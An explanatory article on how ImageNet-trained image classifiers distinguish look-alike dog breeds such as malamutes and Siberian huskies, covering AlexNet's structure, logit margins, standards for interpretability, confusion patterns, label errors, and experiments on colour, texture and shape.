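# How ImageNet classifiers tell similar dog breeds apart, and what remains unexplained

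## What does the network compute, and what would count as explaining it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a guess at what is in it. Since 2012, most of the famous ones have been neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in these calculations, called parameters. Researchers trained many of these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A surprisingly large share of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, so the networks learned to tell similar breeds apart. They can often distinguish a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute, which most people can't do.

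Nobody wrote a rule for telling the two dogs apart. Training produced a set of numbers that works, and anyone can download and inspect them, but they don't include a description of how the dogs differ. Telling apart categories that look this similar is called fine-grained classification. Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks, and one small problem in that field is how ImageNet networks distinguish dog breeds and how much of the answer anyone can put into words.

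### The dog classes

By August 2014 the full ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The categories come from WordNet, a database of English that files each concept under broader ones. The classifiers discussed here learned from a smaller set, which the organisers of a yearly competition settled in 2012. It has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 images per category. No category contains another. Because the set includes individual breeds, it has no general "dog" category, and the correct label for a picture of a dog has to be a breed.

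The organisers of the 2012 ImageNet competition replaced 90 earlier categories with dog breeds to test how well algorithms could tell apart classes that look alike.

Sources disagree about how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues give 120, while the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs. The class list shows that 118 is correct. In WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, which numbers the classes from 0, the breeds run without a gap from Chihuahua at 151 to Mexican hairless at 268. The dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog are listed separately, at 273 to 275. The figure of 120 probably comes from Stanford Dogs, the dataset that Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues introduced in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, or from a side task on dogs in the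 2012 competition, both of which have 120 classes.

Three of the 118 are adjacent on the list: "Eskimo dog, husky" at 248, malamute at 249, and Siberian husky at 250. All are thick-coated sled dogs with pricked ears, and two have "husky" in their names. To collect and label the photographs, the ImageNet team queried search engines with the WordNet names, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare each candidate with a definition and a Wikipedia link and vote on whether it showed the right thing. A check of 1,500 competition test images found 5 errors. That is a good rate over all 1,000 categories, but it doesn't measure errors on sled dogs, which a careful amateur with Wikipedia open could easily mislabel. A network learns to separate the breeds as search engines and voters sorted them, and a kennel club might sort them somewhat differently.

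### One photograph through AlexNet

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, is simple enough to follow from end to end. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) gives the size of every layer.

Preprocessing scales a photograph of a malamute so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, crops it to a square, and cuts out a 224 by 224 patch. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives the patch as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

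The first layer is a convolution with 96 kernels, each a small grid of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network places a kernel over one corner of the patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products plus a constant called the bias. It then moves the kernel four pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the patch. This produces a 55 by 55 map of how well the image matches the kernel's pattern at each position. In the trained AlexNet, the 96 patterns are mostly stripes of various angles and widths, plus some coloured blobs, so this layer represents the malamute as edges and patches of colour.

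Next comes a very simple operation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone: f(x) = max(0, x). Without some such kink the whole stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum of the pixels. What comes out is the neuron's activation at that position. (Krizhevsky and colleagues count every position as a neuron of its own and so arrive at 650,000 of them. It is more useful here to let "neuron" mean the learned detector that the network applies at all positions, in which case the five convolutional layers have 1,376.)

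Pooling then keeps only the largest activation in each 3 by 3 window, with windows two positions apart, which shrinks a 55 by 55 map to 27 by 27. Moving the dog slightly in the frame now makes less difference, but some information about exact position is lost. AlexNet also rescales some activations according to how active the neighbouring maps are, a step that most later networks dropped.

Four more convolutional layers work the same way, but their kernels slide over the previous layer's maps instead of over pixels. After pooling, the fifth convolutional layer leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. These go through two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each, in which every neuron has its own weight for every input, again followed by ReLU. The 4,096 activations of the second fully connected layer, which we call h, are the only information about the photograph that the network uses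 to choose a class.

Krizhevsky and colleagues examined what h preserves by finding the training images whose h was closest to that of each chosen test image. For a dog, these were images of other dogs in various poses, with little pixel-by-pixel resemblance to the test image. So h retains much of the information about an object's kind while discarding much about its pose. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what information distinguishes kinds as similar as a malamute and a husky.

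A last layer computes one score from h for each of the 1,000 classes. These scores are the logits, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

where z_i is the logit of class i. Training adjusted all the parameters, over roughly 90 passes through the images, to raise the average log-probability of the correct label. It took five to six days on two graphics cards. The only information about malamutes in the whole procedure was which photographs carried that label. Krizhevsky and colleagues remark that picking one label out of 1,000 amounts to about 10 bits per image, and none of those bits concerns ears or eyes as such.

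### Where the parameters sit

A neuron has one weight for each of its inputs and one bias, so the layer sizes are enough to tally AlexNet's parameters exactly.

| Layer | Neurons | Inputs to each | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 34,944 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 | 307,456 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 885,120 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 663,936 |
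| Convolution 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 442,624 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 | 37,752,832 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
| Fully connected 3 (logits) | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4,097,000 |
| Total | | | 60,965,224 |

(The 48 and the 192 are half of what one would expect. AlexNet was too big for one graphics card of the time, so its designers split it over two, and in some layers a kernel reads only the maps on its own card.)

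The five convolutional layers hold 2,334,080 parameters, under 4 per cent of the total, while the first fully connected layer holds more than 60 per cent. Convolutional layers have few parameters because each kernel applies the same few hundred or few thousand weights at every position. A layer's share of the parameters is a poor guide to its importance. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

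ResNet-152, a 152-layer network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, also has about 60 million parameters, but nearly all of them are in convolutions and it has only one fully connected layer. Explaining two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore be quite different tasks.

### Between two breeds, the last step is linear

The logit of class a is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a bias: z_a = w_a·h + b_a, where w_a is that class's list of 4,096 weights. Subtract the logit of another class b and the result is the logit margin:

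z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b)·h + (b_a − b_b)

Breed a ranks above breed b when the margin is positive and below it when the margin is negative. The two softmax probabilities have the same denominator, so the odds of a against b are exp(z_a − z_b), regardless of the scores for the other 998 classes. A margin of 0.7 means odds of about 2 to 1, and a margin of 3 means about 20 to 1. AlexNet's competition predictions average the probabilities from ten patches of each image, and this formula is exact for each patch but does not carry over to the average.

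Explaining why the malamute logit is high therefore does not explain why the answer is malamute rather than husky. Suppose an entry of h responds to thick grey fur and has the value 2, with a weight of 0.30 for malamute and 0.28 for Siberian husky (the numbers are made up). It adds 0.60 to the malamute logit, which may be one of the largest contributions, but only 0.04 to the margin between the two logits. Most of what makes a picture look like a malamute also makes it look like a husky, so it largely cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other.

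The margin is thus a sum of 4,096 products and a constant, and a short script can print all of them for any photograph. Since ReLU leaves no entry of h below zero, the sign of an entry's weight difference determines which of the two breeds it can favour in any image. The same 4,096 entries are used for all 6,903 pairs of breeds, but each pair has its own list of weight differences. This fully explains the arithmetic of the last step, but nobody would learn from it what to look for in a dog to tell two breeds apart.

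*Fine-grained Categorization* (Göring, Freytag and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with hand-designed features, entered in the 120-breed side task that same year. The paper uses huskies as its example of breeds that hardly differ. The program cut the dog out of its background, searched for the head by looking for three circles in a triangle (two eyes and a nose), and summarised each dog by counts of local shapes, colour names and fine textures. A linear classifier then weighed these up, much as AlexNet's last layer weighs up h. The system did far worse than learned networks would. But unlike in a learned network, every number entering the decision had a known meaning from the start, because a person had chosen it, so Göring and colleagues could test the features one at a time. Shape over the whole image was the most useful, with an average precision of 0.19 by itself, against 0.05 for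 colour names.

Each entry of h is a weighted sum of 4,096 other activations, each of those is a weighted sum of 9,216 more, and so on down to the pixels. At each training step, Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout, which switched off a random half or so of the neurons in both 4,096-neuron layers so that no neuron could depend on particular others being there. This probably spread the evidence for a breed over many entries of h rather than a small group, but that is a guess about AlexNet, and they did not measure it.

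### What would count as an explanation

Interpretability researchers have no agreed test for whether someone understands a network. The most useful starting point is a definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on networks' internal mechanisms. By this definition, someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing the mechanism lets them predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. The second condition is lenient, because a researcher could meet it by finding a value in the fourth layer that changes the network's answer from malamute to husky when adjusted, without knowing what that value represents.

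If we ask which differences between two breeds the network uses, the answer has to be a statement about dogs. An articulated account is a statement of which visible properties decide between the two breeds and how they combine. It should name properties that a person can check in a photograph, predict the network's choices on new images, give the effect of changing a property, and account for most of the margin between the breeds' scores. An invented example is "Between malamute and Siberian husky, brown eyes add 1.2 to the malamute's lead in AlexNet, a narrow muzzle takes off 0.9, and everything else together rarely changes the outcome."

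An explanation should name properties that a person can check, mainly because vague ones can't be proved wrong. "A malamute-like expression" will fit any picture that the network labels a malamute. People also find meanings easily. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, a language model, in which annotators read dramatically different meanings into the same internal direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. They note that even arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible descriptions. A network may depend on something for which nobody has a word, but researchers may still be able to describe it once they find it. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) turned out to use Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect but could then describe without difficulty. Part of the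 breed decision may still have no short description in visual terms, in which case the standard would go unmet even if researchers did nothing wrong.

An account of the network must be tested by predicting its choices on new images, because an account written to fit a handful of photographs will fit those photographs. Even then, predicting its choices well on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that the account describes the network at all. AlexNet is right often enough that a breed judge who had never heard of it could predict many of its choices by naming the dog correctly. The informative cases are those where the network is wrong or the dog is odd in some way. Sharkey and colleagues likewise list explaining unusual failures among the ways to validate a description.

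In photographs of sled dogs, eye colour goes along with build and markings, and perhaps with snow and harnesses. An explanation based on blue eyes might therefore predict the network's output well even if the network was using something else that blue-eyed dogs tend to have. Sharkey and colleagues mention a similar case, the finding that image models identify certain fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A better test is to intervene by repainting the eyes brown, leaving the rest of the picture alone, and seeing whether the margin moves by the predicted amount. Even this test is imperfect, because an edited photograph may resemble nothing in the training set, and networks can behave strangely on such images.

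Suppose repainting the eyes lowers the margin from 3.0 to 2.7, exactly as the account predicted. The claim about eyes is true, but nine-tenths of the margin is still unexplained, so we also need to ask how much an account covers. Coverage is hard to measure as a share of the margin because contributions of opposite sign cancel. If evidence worth +8 and −5 leaves a margin of 3, an account of the +8 alone would seem to cover the margin more than twice over. A better measure is how closely the predicted margin follows the real one over many images. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and "most" can reasonably mean more than half of the variation. A stricter check, also on Sharkey and colleagues' list, is to build a replacement part by hand from the description and put it into the network. Researchers have done this for neurons that detect curves, which are much simpler than breeds.

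Human experts would probably fail this standard too. A breed judge gives reasons, but nobody has shown that those reasons account for most of the judgement. It still seems fair to ask more of a network, because we can easily read 4,096 numbers out of it and rerun the same judgement with one of them changed, which we cannot do with a judge. The field's record is another reason to ask for more. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have commonly conflated hypotheses with conclusions, and that faithful explanations are often hard to distinguish from merely plausible ones.

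The evidence we can judge by this standard comes from several networks, including AlexNet. Much of the detailed work on single neurons and the connections between them is on InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), which Google used to win the 2014 competition. Other results come from ResNets of various depths and from vision transformers, a later design that cuts the image into square patches and mixes information between them using a mechanism called attention. All of these networks normally end in the same linear step, so the margin identity holds for each. The number of entries in h varies, with 1,024 in InceptionV1, 2,048 in ResNet-152 and 768 in a common mid-sized vision transformer.

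The meanings of the entries do not carry over in the same way. The 300th entry of h in one network is unrelated to the 300th in another. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. It proposes that similar features form in different networks, but labels the proposal speculative. A finding about huskies in InceptionV1 is therefore established only for that network until someone repeats it in another.

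## Which breeds are confused, and where in the network do they separate?

A confusion matrix shows which classes a network mixes up. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images of the row's class that the network put in the column's class. Correct answers fall on the diagonal and errors everywhere else. For ImageNet the matrix has a million cells, and when the classes are in arbitrary order, the errors look randomly scattered.

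Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, describe a program called Blocks that finds a better order for the classes in a confusion matrix. They ran publicly available networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (labelled images kept out of training) and placed classes that the networks confuse next to each other. Two large blocks appeared along the diagonal, one of natural things such as plants and animals, and one of man-made things. Together they contained over 98 per cent of the errors, and smaller blocks within each contained most of that block's errors. WordNet's hierarchy gives the same grouping, although the networks had no access to it in training.

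The 98 per cent is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because with only two blocks, a network that guessed at random would make about half its errors inside them. While preparing a 2021 user study of heatmaps, Giang Nguyen and two co-authors found that ResNet-34 put only 71 of 5,881 ImageNet dog photographs (1.2 per cent) into a non-dog class. Anwar, Barnes and Petersson (2020), in *A Systematic Evaluation*, put the same network's error over all ImageNet classes at about 27 per cent. If its error on dogs is close to that, more than nine in ten of its mistakes on dog photographs confuse one breed with another.

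Alsallakh and colleagues say that AlexNet frequently confuses certain types of dogs, but they give no counts for particular pairs. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* comes closest to listing the confused breeds. To sort the errors of 962 networks by type, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) went through the 1,000 classes by hand and formed 161 groups that an untrained person could reasonably mix up. Fifteen of the groups consist of dog breeds. The husky group has six members: Eskimo dog, malamute, Siberian husky, Samoyed, Norwegian elkhound and keeshond. The corgi group has only the Pembroke and the Cardigan, and the toy dog group has 31 members.

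Classes can be grouped by what people think looks alike. After allowing for images that fit several labels, confusion within these groups accounts for up to 88 per cent of a network's errors on living things and at most 50 per cent on man-made things. The groups may not match the classes a network represents as similar. For example, wolves have their own group, so mistaking a malamute for a timber wolf doesn't count as confusion within a group, but mistaking it for a keeshond does.

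### Broad groups first, breeds last

Alsallakh and colleagues also recorded the confusion matrix as AlexNet trained. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), the large blocks were already visible. After the second, they were more distinct, and smaller groups had begun to emerge inside them. By the end of training, most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups. The neurons changed in a matching order, with those in early layers settling within the first two epochs and later changes increasingly limited to the last layers.

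The order in which groups of images separate during training suggests that they also separate in some order across the network's layers. To test this, the researchers froze the network and, for each layer, trained a new linear classifier, like the network's own last layer, on that layer's activations for every image. If the classifier separates two groups, the layer carries the information needed to tell them apart in a form that a network's last layer could use.

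Classifiers trained on early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the network's final output did, but separating narrow groups required deeper layers. Even at its final output, AlexNet could tell dogs from other things but often got the breed wrong. InceptionV1, which is much deeper, was more accurate on classes that look very similar. Its designers had argued that adding convolutional layers would improve accuracy on such classes.

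In these networks, "dog" becomes readable at earlier layers than the breed does. This result gives only the order, and Alsallakh and colleagues don't identify a layer at which malamutes separate from huskies. A classifier trained on a layer's activations also shows only what can be read out of that layer, which may differ from what the later layers use. If the classifier fails at an early layer, no weighted sum of that layer's activations distinguishes the breeds, but the information may still be there, because the pixels contain all of it.

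More depth doesn't help every class. InceptionV1 did worse than AlexNet on "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar", and for those classes a classifier trained on InceptionV1's middle layers beat the network's final output. This is evidence that the extra layers help with breeds because breeds are hard in a particular way, not because a deeper network is better at everything. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

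Blocks can also rank single neurons by how well they pick out a group of classes G. For a neuron N the score is

R_G(N) = Q_1/4(responses to images in G) / Q_3/4(responses to all other images)

where Q_1/4 is the value that a quarter of the responses fall below and Q_3/4 the value that three-quarters fall below. A score above 1 means that the neuron responds to at least three-quarters of the group more strongly than to three-quarters of everything else. Alsallakh and colleagues tried it on wheeled vehicles in InceptionV1. No neuron in an early layer picked out vehicles specifically, but several in a later layer did, and some of the neurons that respond to vehicles respond strongly to mammals too, apparently because they detect a pose that both share. Among natural things, combinations of shape and pose distinguished mammals from birds and insects, while colour cut across groups. Such features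 would identify a dog as a mammal without being of much use for its breed.

Finally, they used the hierarchy to improve AlexNet. They attached extra branches to its convolutional layers and trained each branch to identify groups of classes rather than individual classes, with three broad groups at the first layer and more groups at each later one. They removed the branches after training, so the final network was the same size as the original. Compared with the standard AlexNet, top-1 error (how often the first guess is wrong) fell from 42.6 to 34.33 per cent, and top-5 error (how often the right label is missing from the top five guesses) fell from 19.6 to 13.02 per cent.

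Alsallakh and colleagues credit the whole gain to the hierarchy. That seems too strong, because they report no control in which the branches learn arbitrary groups. Extra branches send a training signal straight to the early layers, which might help even if the groups were arbitrary. Alsallakh and colleagues also don't break the gain down by class, so it is unclear how much of it came from classifying dogs better.

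### How often the breed is right

Most accuracy figures for dog breeds alone come from Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, 12,000 training images and 8,580 test images. Researchers usually fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet, which means they replace its last layer and continue training on the dogs. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *PCNN* and got 78.75 per cent of test images right with ResNet-18, 82.58 per cent with ResNet-34 and 85.82 per cent with ResNet-50. Anwar and colleagues got 83.4 per cent with ResNet-50, so a different training recipe can change accuracy by about two percentage points.

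Recent results are not much higher. In *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?* (November 2026), Kriuk and Sobhy fine-tuned DINOv2 ViT-S/14, a small vision transformer, and reached 86.1 per cent accuracy with images 224 pixels wide and 87.4 per cent at 448 pixels. Doubling the width raised accuracy by 1.3 points on dogs, compared with 2.9 on a large set of North American birds. Dogs fill about 71 per cent of the frame on average in these photographs and the birds about 48 per cent, so a lack of visible detail probably doesn't cause most breed errors.

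The highest of these scores is older. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned a range of ordinary ImageNet networks on Stanford Dogs and on CUB, a standard set of 200 kinds of bird:

| Network | Dogs, % right | Birds, % right |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.4 | 84.7 |
| DenseNet161 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 92.4 | 84.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 93.6 | 85.6 |

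All the dog figures in the table may be inflated. Stanford Dogs is a subset of ImageNet, as Anwar and colleagues note, and its breeds are nearly the same as ImageNet's. These networks were therefore probably first trained on many of the test photographs, labeled by breed. Neither Anwar and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect, and the table gives only weak evidence of it. The EfficientNets do about 8 points better on dogs than on birds, while DenseNet161 does slightly worse on dogs. A network that had fitted ImageNet very closely could do better on dogs because it had memorized some of the test images, or because it had learned dogs well from ImageNet.

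Overlap between training and test images can also lower a score. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found 797 ImageNet validation images that also occur in the training set, every one under a different label. Removing them raised the accuracy of one network, EfficientNetV2, by about a point. Stanford Dogs labels should mostly agree with ImageNet's, so overlap is more likely to inflate scores there. A clean test would retrain the network on ImageNet without the Stanford Dogs test images and measure how far the score falls. Even then, the network would have learned from roughly 100,000 labelled photographs of the same breeds before fine-tuning, so the score would reflect ImageNet training at least as much as fine-tuning on the 12,000 Stanford Dogs training images.

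### People and dogs

In 2014, Andrej Karpathy made the first careful comparison between an ImageNet classifier and a person. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* describes how he trained himself on the 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,500 test images through an interface that showed 13 examples of each class. His top-5 error was 5.1 per cent, against 6.8 per cent for InceptionV1 on the same images. The network typically made mistakes on small objects, photographic filters and abstract depictions, while Karpathy typically confused similar dog breeds or forgot that a class existed.

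A person or network that can't tell a malamute from a Siberian husky can list both, add the Eskimo dog, and still have two of the five guesses left. Comparing their accuracy with five guesses therefore gives little evidence about which is better at distinguishing look-alike breeds.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, allowed one guess per picture and accepted any label that correctly described something in it. Five of the researchers practised for months, including drills on dogs and on terriers with immediate feedback. They wrote a 400-page labelling guide, used American Kennel Club material, and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about the hardest cases. The best of the five then scored 97.3 per cent on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the best network scored 95.5 per cent.

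People's overall lead over the networks came from objects. On the 590 classes of inanimate things, the best person scored above 99 per cent and the best network 95. If that person also had the top overall score, their accuracy on the other 410 classes, which include the dogs, was at most about 95 per cent, no better than the network's. Shankar and colleagues report that people made more of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds, while the networks' accuracy was more even. The sample had equal numbers from each class, so it contained only about 118 dogs, and any accuracy on dogs alone would be uncertain by about 6 points either way. Still, it seems safe to say that by 2020 a good network was at least as accurate on breeds as a determined amateur, and far more accurate than someone who had not practised.

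### How much of the confusion is in the labels?

Some apparent classifier errors are labeling errors. Kisel and colleagues point out that the paid workers who voted on ImageNet's photographs had no alternative labels to choose from. A worker who saw a Siberian husky under the name "Eskimo dog, husky" could therefore vote yes in good faith.

This procedure mislabelled many images of some wild animals. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the validation images of four members of the weasel family. Only 44 per cent of the weasels, 32 per cent of the polecats and 2 per cent of the black-footed ferrets had originally been labelled correctly. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) found that 12.3 per cent of all ImageNet's wildlife images were mislabelled.

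Dog labels may be more accurate than labels for animals such as ferrets, which strangers usually can't identify by species. Shankar and colleagues call the dog labels high quality because they derive from Flickr descriptions, often written by the dog's owner, who usually knows the breed. But Nguyen and colleagues, who worked with images of birds, cars and dogs, call the dog images the noisiest, though they may mean the pictures rather than the labels. Some dogs are also mixed-breed, and a photograph may not be enough for anyone to identify their breeds.

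Later relabelling has done little to resolve this. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the whole validation set and found them much cleaner in general, but only about as good as the old ones for fine-grained classes that non-experts can't separate. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used more careful reviewers, who looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 13 times as long on each label as the paid workers. Even these reviewers agreed on only 77 per cent of images.

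The husky and corgi groups don't answer the question either, because Peychev and colleagues' method doesn't check the labels. If a network calls a dog labeled Pembroke a Cardigan, they count it as a minor error by the network. They cite an expert review of 676 apparent mistakes by two of the best networks, across all kinds of classes. In 298 of these, the network was right, the image was ambiguous or the original label was faulty. So for strong networks, bad or doubtful labels could plausibly explain a large part of the remaining breed confusion.

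Wrong labels can't explain most of the errors made by weaker networks. On the same labelled test images from Stanford Dogs, ResNet-18 gets 21 per cent wrong and EfficientNet-B7 gets 6.4 per cent wrong. Unless EfficientNet-B7 has memorised many wrong labels, at least two-thirds of ResNet-18's errors must be real misidentifications. EfficientNet-B7's errors come to about 550 photographs, few enough for a breed judge to check one by one.

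Such a check would still miss consistent labeling errors. If Siberian huskies are regularly labeled "Eskimo dog, husky" in both the training and test images, a network that learns the mistake is scored as correct.

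## Which visible properties do breed decisions depend on?

Researchers can test directly what a classifier depends on by altering a photograph and checking whether its prediction changes. They only need to be able to run the network, not inspect its internals. They have recoloured dogs, smoothed their coats, shuffled square pieces of pictures, and painted over noses. Most of these experiments address ImageNet in general, so the results for dogs are often a few rows in an appendix, and several studies merge all the breeds into a single "dog" category.

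### Colour

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, relies on colour. In the validation images it classified correctly, they shifted every pixel's red, green and blue values to the next colour channel, once in each direction. A red-brown patch of coat with red 150, green 80 and blue 40 turns violet with one shift and green with the other. They then averaged the number of photographs that kept their correct label over the two shifts.

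| Breed | Correct before the swap | Still correct after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone | 31 | 0.0 |
| Rhodesian ridgeback | 35 | 0.0 |
| Rottweiler | 42 | 1.2 |
| Gordon setter | 36 | 1.4 |
| Irish terrier | 33 | 1.5 |
| Vizsla | 35 | 2.9 |
| Welsh springer spaniel | 39 | 3.8 |
| Airedale | 37 | 5.4 |
| Bloodhound | 18 | 5.6 |
| Pembroke corgi | 41 | 7.3 |
| Weimaraner | 44 | 96.6 |
| Sealyham terrier | 39 | 98.7 |

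The first ten breeds are among the 19 worst-affected of the 1,000 classes, and most of the other nine are food, such as pizza and French loaf. The Weimaraner and the Sealyham are among the 19 least affected. For comparison, school buses kept 8.3 per cent of their correct labels and minivans kept 83.3 per cent.

VGG16 might depend heavily on a Weimaraner's greyness, but swapping the colour channels couldn't detect this. A grey or white pixel has nearly equal red, green and blue values, so swapping them barely changes it. The grey Weimaraner and the white Sealyham therefore looked much the same after the swap.

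The Weimaraners are still useful as a control. The swap recolours the grass and the sofa along with the dog, but VGG16 kept recognising the breed, so strange surroundings alone don't explain the failures. Most of a Rottweiler is black, which the swap also leaves unchanged, so the main change to the dog is in its tan markings. Recolouring those seems to be enough to make VGG16 miss the breed almost every time.

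Malamutes and Siberian huskies appear in neither list of 19, which puts their figures somewhere between 7 and 96 per cent.

Removing colour from photographs reduces accuracy much less than making the colour wrong. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy over 16 broad categories when photographs were converted to greyscale. Greyscale also caused only a minor loss in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds. This comparison involves different networks as well as different alterations. Greyscale only removes evidence about colour, whereas turning a redbone green adds evidence against every breed. A fairer test would repaint each dog in a colour found in another breed.

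### Texture and shape

Coat is harder to separate from build than colour is, because any picture of a coat also contains outlines. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested images in which texture, such as coat, conflicts with shape, such as build. They define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a patch of elephant skin, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. They made 1,280 of these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. ResNet-50 classified one of them, a cat with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant.

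People and networks sorted the same images into 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for InceptionV1, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

A network can also classify many ImageNet images correctly from small details alone. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that combines evidence from small patches of an image without using their arrangement. With patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2 per cent of the image's area, BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses 87.6 per cent of the time. With 17-pixel patches, it matched AlexNet's accuracy.

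Neither result provides much evidence about how networks tell breeds apart. Geirhos and colleagues mapped every breed to "dog", so a network that answered "Pekinese" to the outline of a husky got full credit for shape. Dogs make up 11.8 per cent of the classes BagNet was tested on, so a network that misclassified every dog could still score 88.2 per cent. BagNet surely gets some dogs right, but we can't work out how many from its overall score.

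In another experiment, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which destroys the original textures, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its preference for shape was 81 per cent, against 22 for the standard network, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2 per cent, against 76.1. If coats carry a large part of the information about breed, accuracy on dogs should have fallen by more than the overall 16 points. Running both networks on the validation images would be enough to check this.

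Burgert and colleagues dispute the idea of a texture bias. They object that the "texture" in the conflict images included colours and bits of outline, and that it covered more area because it filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network may prefer one cue in a forced choice and still depend on the other in ordinary pictures.

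They instead weakened one property at a time and measured the loss in accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid of blocks and shuffling them, and reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures, again over 16 broad categories.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Greyscale |
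|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on "local shape", their name for what the finer shuffle destroys, and that better training considerably reduces this reliance. The finer shuffle uses blocks about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than a BagNet patch, so apart from the seams it should make little difference to a network that, like BagNet, only adds up evidence from small patches. The basic ResNet-50, however, lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy. Small details may be enough to do well on ImageNet, but an ordinary ResNet-50 apparently also uses how they fit together.

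I would put less weight on the comparison between shape and texture, because the treatments differ in strength.

By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter leaves about 52 per cent of a picture's texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18 per cent of its shape. The shuffle also adds seams, so as a control they drew the seams of an 8 × 8 shuffle over intact pictures. These lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54 per cent, while real shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent. Disrupting shape therefore does lower the score, but part of the drop comes from the seams.

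Work from 2026 hasn't settled the argument. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises the categories used in conflict tests. Cars and boats, for example, have much the same metal surface, so their "texture" identifies neither. The paper proposes a new set with ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as the hourglass, and ten by texture, such as the cheetah. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a conflict test on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in which standard networks again mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape.

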